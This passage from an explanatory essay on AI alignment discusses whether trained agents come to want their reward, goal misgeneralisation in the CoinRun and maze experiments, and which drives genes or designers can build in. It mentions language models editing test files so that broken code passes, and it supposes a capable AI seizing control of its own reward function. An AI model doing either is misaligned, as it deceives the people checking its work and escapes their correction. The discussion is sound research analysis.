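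There is strong evidence that ordinary homes have little lasting effect on adult personality, which counts against any theory in which parents' rewards permanently shape a child. It is much weaker evidence for Byrnes's claim that genes act largely through the reward function. A reader of his 2023 essay pointed out that a child who inherits a small, weak body has more reason to fear aggressive people, and could become anxious even with an ordinary reward function. Genes might also affect how fast people learn. As with the simulated animals, we can't tell from behaviour alone which inherited setting produced it.

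### Whether an agent comes to want its reward

An AI's designers choose its reward function directly, and Byrnes regards that choice as a central problem of AI safety. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people misunderstand what a reward function does. He claims that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also claims that a reward function's actual effect is to change the agent's network, so it isn't a measure of how good outcomes are.

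The update rule behind PPO and GRPO helps explain this. Leaving out clipping, each step changes the weights in proportion to

A × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

where A is now the action's advantage. The reward thus affects how strongly training reinforces an action, but the policy itself need not contain any representation of reward. An agent rewarded for picking up litter gets better at recognising litter, looking for it and putting it away, and Turner sees no reason to assume that it also comes to want the number.

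The pseudonymous writer Gwern disputes how widely this applies. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites his argument that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of algorithms. The foragers in the second section are a clear case, because they planned for reward and so changing the reward function would have changed their behaviour at the next step. A policy trained with PPO would behave as before until further updates changed its habits. Turner's argument fits agents like the PPO policy much better than agents that plan for reward, and a capable AI may combine learned habits with planning.

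Byrnes takes a position between them. He would soften Turner's claim to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward, but he still thinks the innate reward function has an outsized influence on what people end up pursuing. In his account, people decide whether to do something, such as take cocaine, by how appealing the thought of it feels at that moment rather than by adding up future rewards. Past rewards have shaped that feeling.

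Language models that cheat on tests have reopened the dispute. If a model edits a test file so that its broken program passes, it might want reward, or want to pass tests, or have a habit that training happened to reinforce. In a later defence of his essay, Turner argues that even reading a model's written reasoning doesn't strictly distinguish between these explanations, and that researchers need more careful tests of its primary motivations. He is right that cheating alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, but any damage it does is the same whether the model wanted the reward or only acted as if it did.

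In slides from 2026, De Font Reaulx offers another account, in which rewards are evidence about what is valuable. In the standard theory, an agent learns from reward and also seeks it. Here, the agent seeks a hidden quantity and each reward is an observation of it, so other evidence can also change what the agent wants. Someone who reads that a donut has 600 calories may want it less, even if they have never had a bad experience with donuts.

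### The coin at the end of the level

A 2022 experiment shows how an agent can earn full reward and still learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the right-hand end of every level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so its skills had carried over to the new levels but the intended goal had not. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation.

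During training, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward, so this is effect (b), a tie, like the one between colour and shape in the toy-block example. Varying the coin's position in a few levels breaks the tie. Suppose the coin is in a random place in 2 percent of training levels, and an agent that runs right happens to touch it in half of those. That agent collects the coin in 99 percent of levels and a true coin-seeker collects it in 100 percent, so training slightly favours the coin-seeker. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels made the failure much less common.

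Some researchers conclude that agents learn the simplest goal that fits their training. Running right is simpler for a network than finding a coin and planning a route to it. The shallow ant networks that headed straight for a goal behind a wall also fit this view. If this view holds generally, an AI trained on examples of good conduct might learn a simpler goal, such as getting approval.

But what counts as simple depends on the learner. In another of the 2022 tests, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour, a seemingly simpler feature than shape. Researchers later trained more than 1,000 agents on a reduced version of the maze and found that the agents detected the goal through one particular colour channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary,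 and retraining with a different random seed could change the agents' preferences. A general preference for simplicity wouldn't have predicted which channel they used. "Be honest" may also be much simpler for a language model that has already learned human concepts from text than for an untrained network.

It is also doubtful that such an agent has a single goal. In 2023, a team including Turner examined a network that had learned to find cheese near the top-right corner of mazes. In new mazes, it sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the situation. The team found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly steer the agent by changing them. This supports Turner's view that reward builds several context-dependent habits, at least in a small network that doesn't plan.

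### Which drives a designer can build in

Turner applies a similar argument to evolution. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he notes how hard it is to find the concept of a tree inside a trained network. Genes would have the same difficulty locating the concept of death in a brain, because each brain learns the concept for itself and probably stores it in a different place. He infers that genes can't directly specify a fear of death or many other human values and biases.

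Byrnes largely agrees. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, he imagines designing a songbird. The bird needs to sing well, but "I want to be able to sing well" is too complicated a thought for a genetic mechanism to find and reward, so the designer has to reward something easier to detect. The simulated prey that evolved a fear of predators did not face this problem, because the sight of a predator was already an input to their reward function.

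One objection is that genes could identify a concept by example. They might encode a few crude images of trees and, once the brain had developed, connect a drive to whichever neurons responded most strongly. Some evolutionary psychologists object more broadly that the argument would rule out far too much, since genes build hearts and spines without scanning one. Supporters of Turner's view reply that evolution clearly does shape human values, and that the difficulty only limits how it does so. The comparison with hearts doesn't remove the difficulty, because building a heart doesn't require genes to locate something its owner learned.

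Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and instead choose rewards for the habits of thought they build. Byrnes shares his starting point but expects a learner to keep drifting towards whatever its reward function favours, as the second child drifted away from parties. If developers fix an AI's weights before release, it keeps its habits from training, but if it goes on learning from the same reward, a mistake in that reward can gradually undo good habits. A very capable AI might prevent this by protecting its own values, for example by taking control of its reward function, which people can't do with theirs. But its values would have to be good before it took control.

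Byrnes has kept looking to human nature for a better reward function. He estimates that the innate reward function might take thousands of lines of code to describe, while everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. His work in 2025 and 2026 focuses on social drives, including an "approval reward" that makes people enjoy being thought well of. In his account, this drive leads people both to uphold norms and to seek status, so a designer who copied it into an AI would have to work out which of the two it would produce in the AI.
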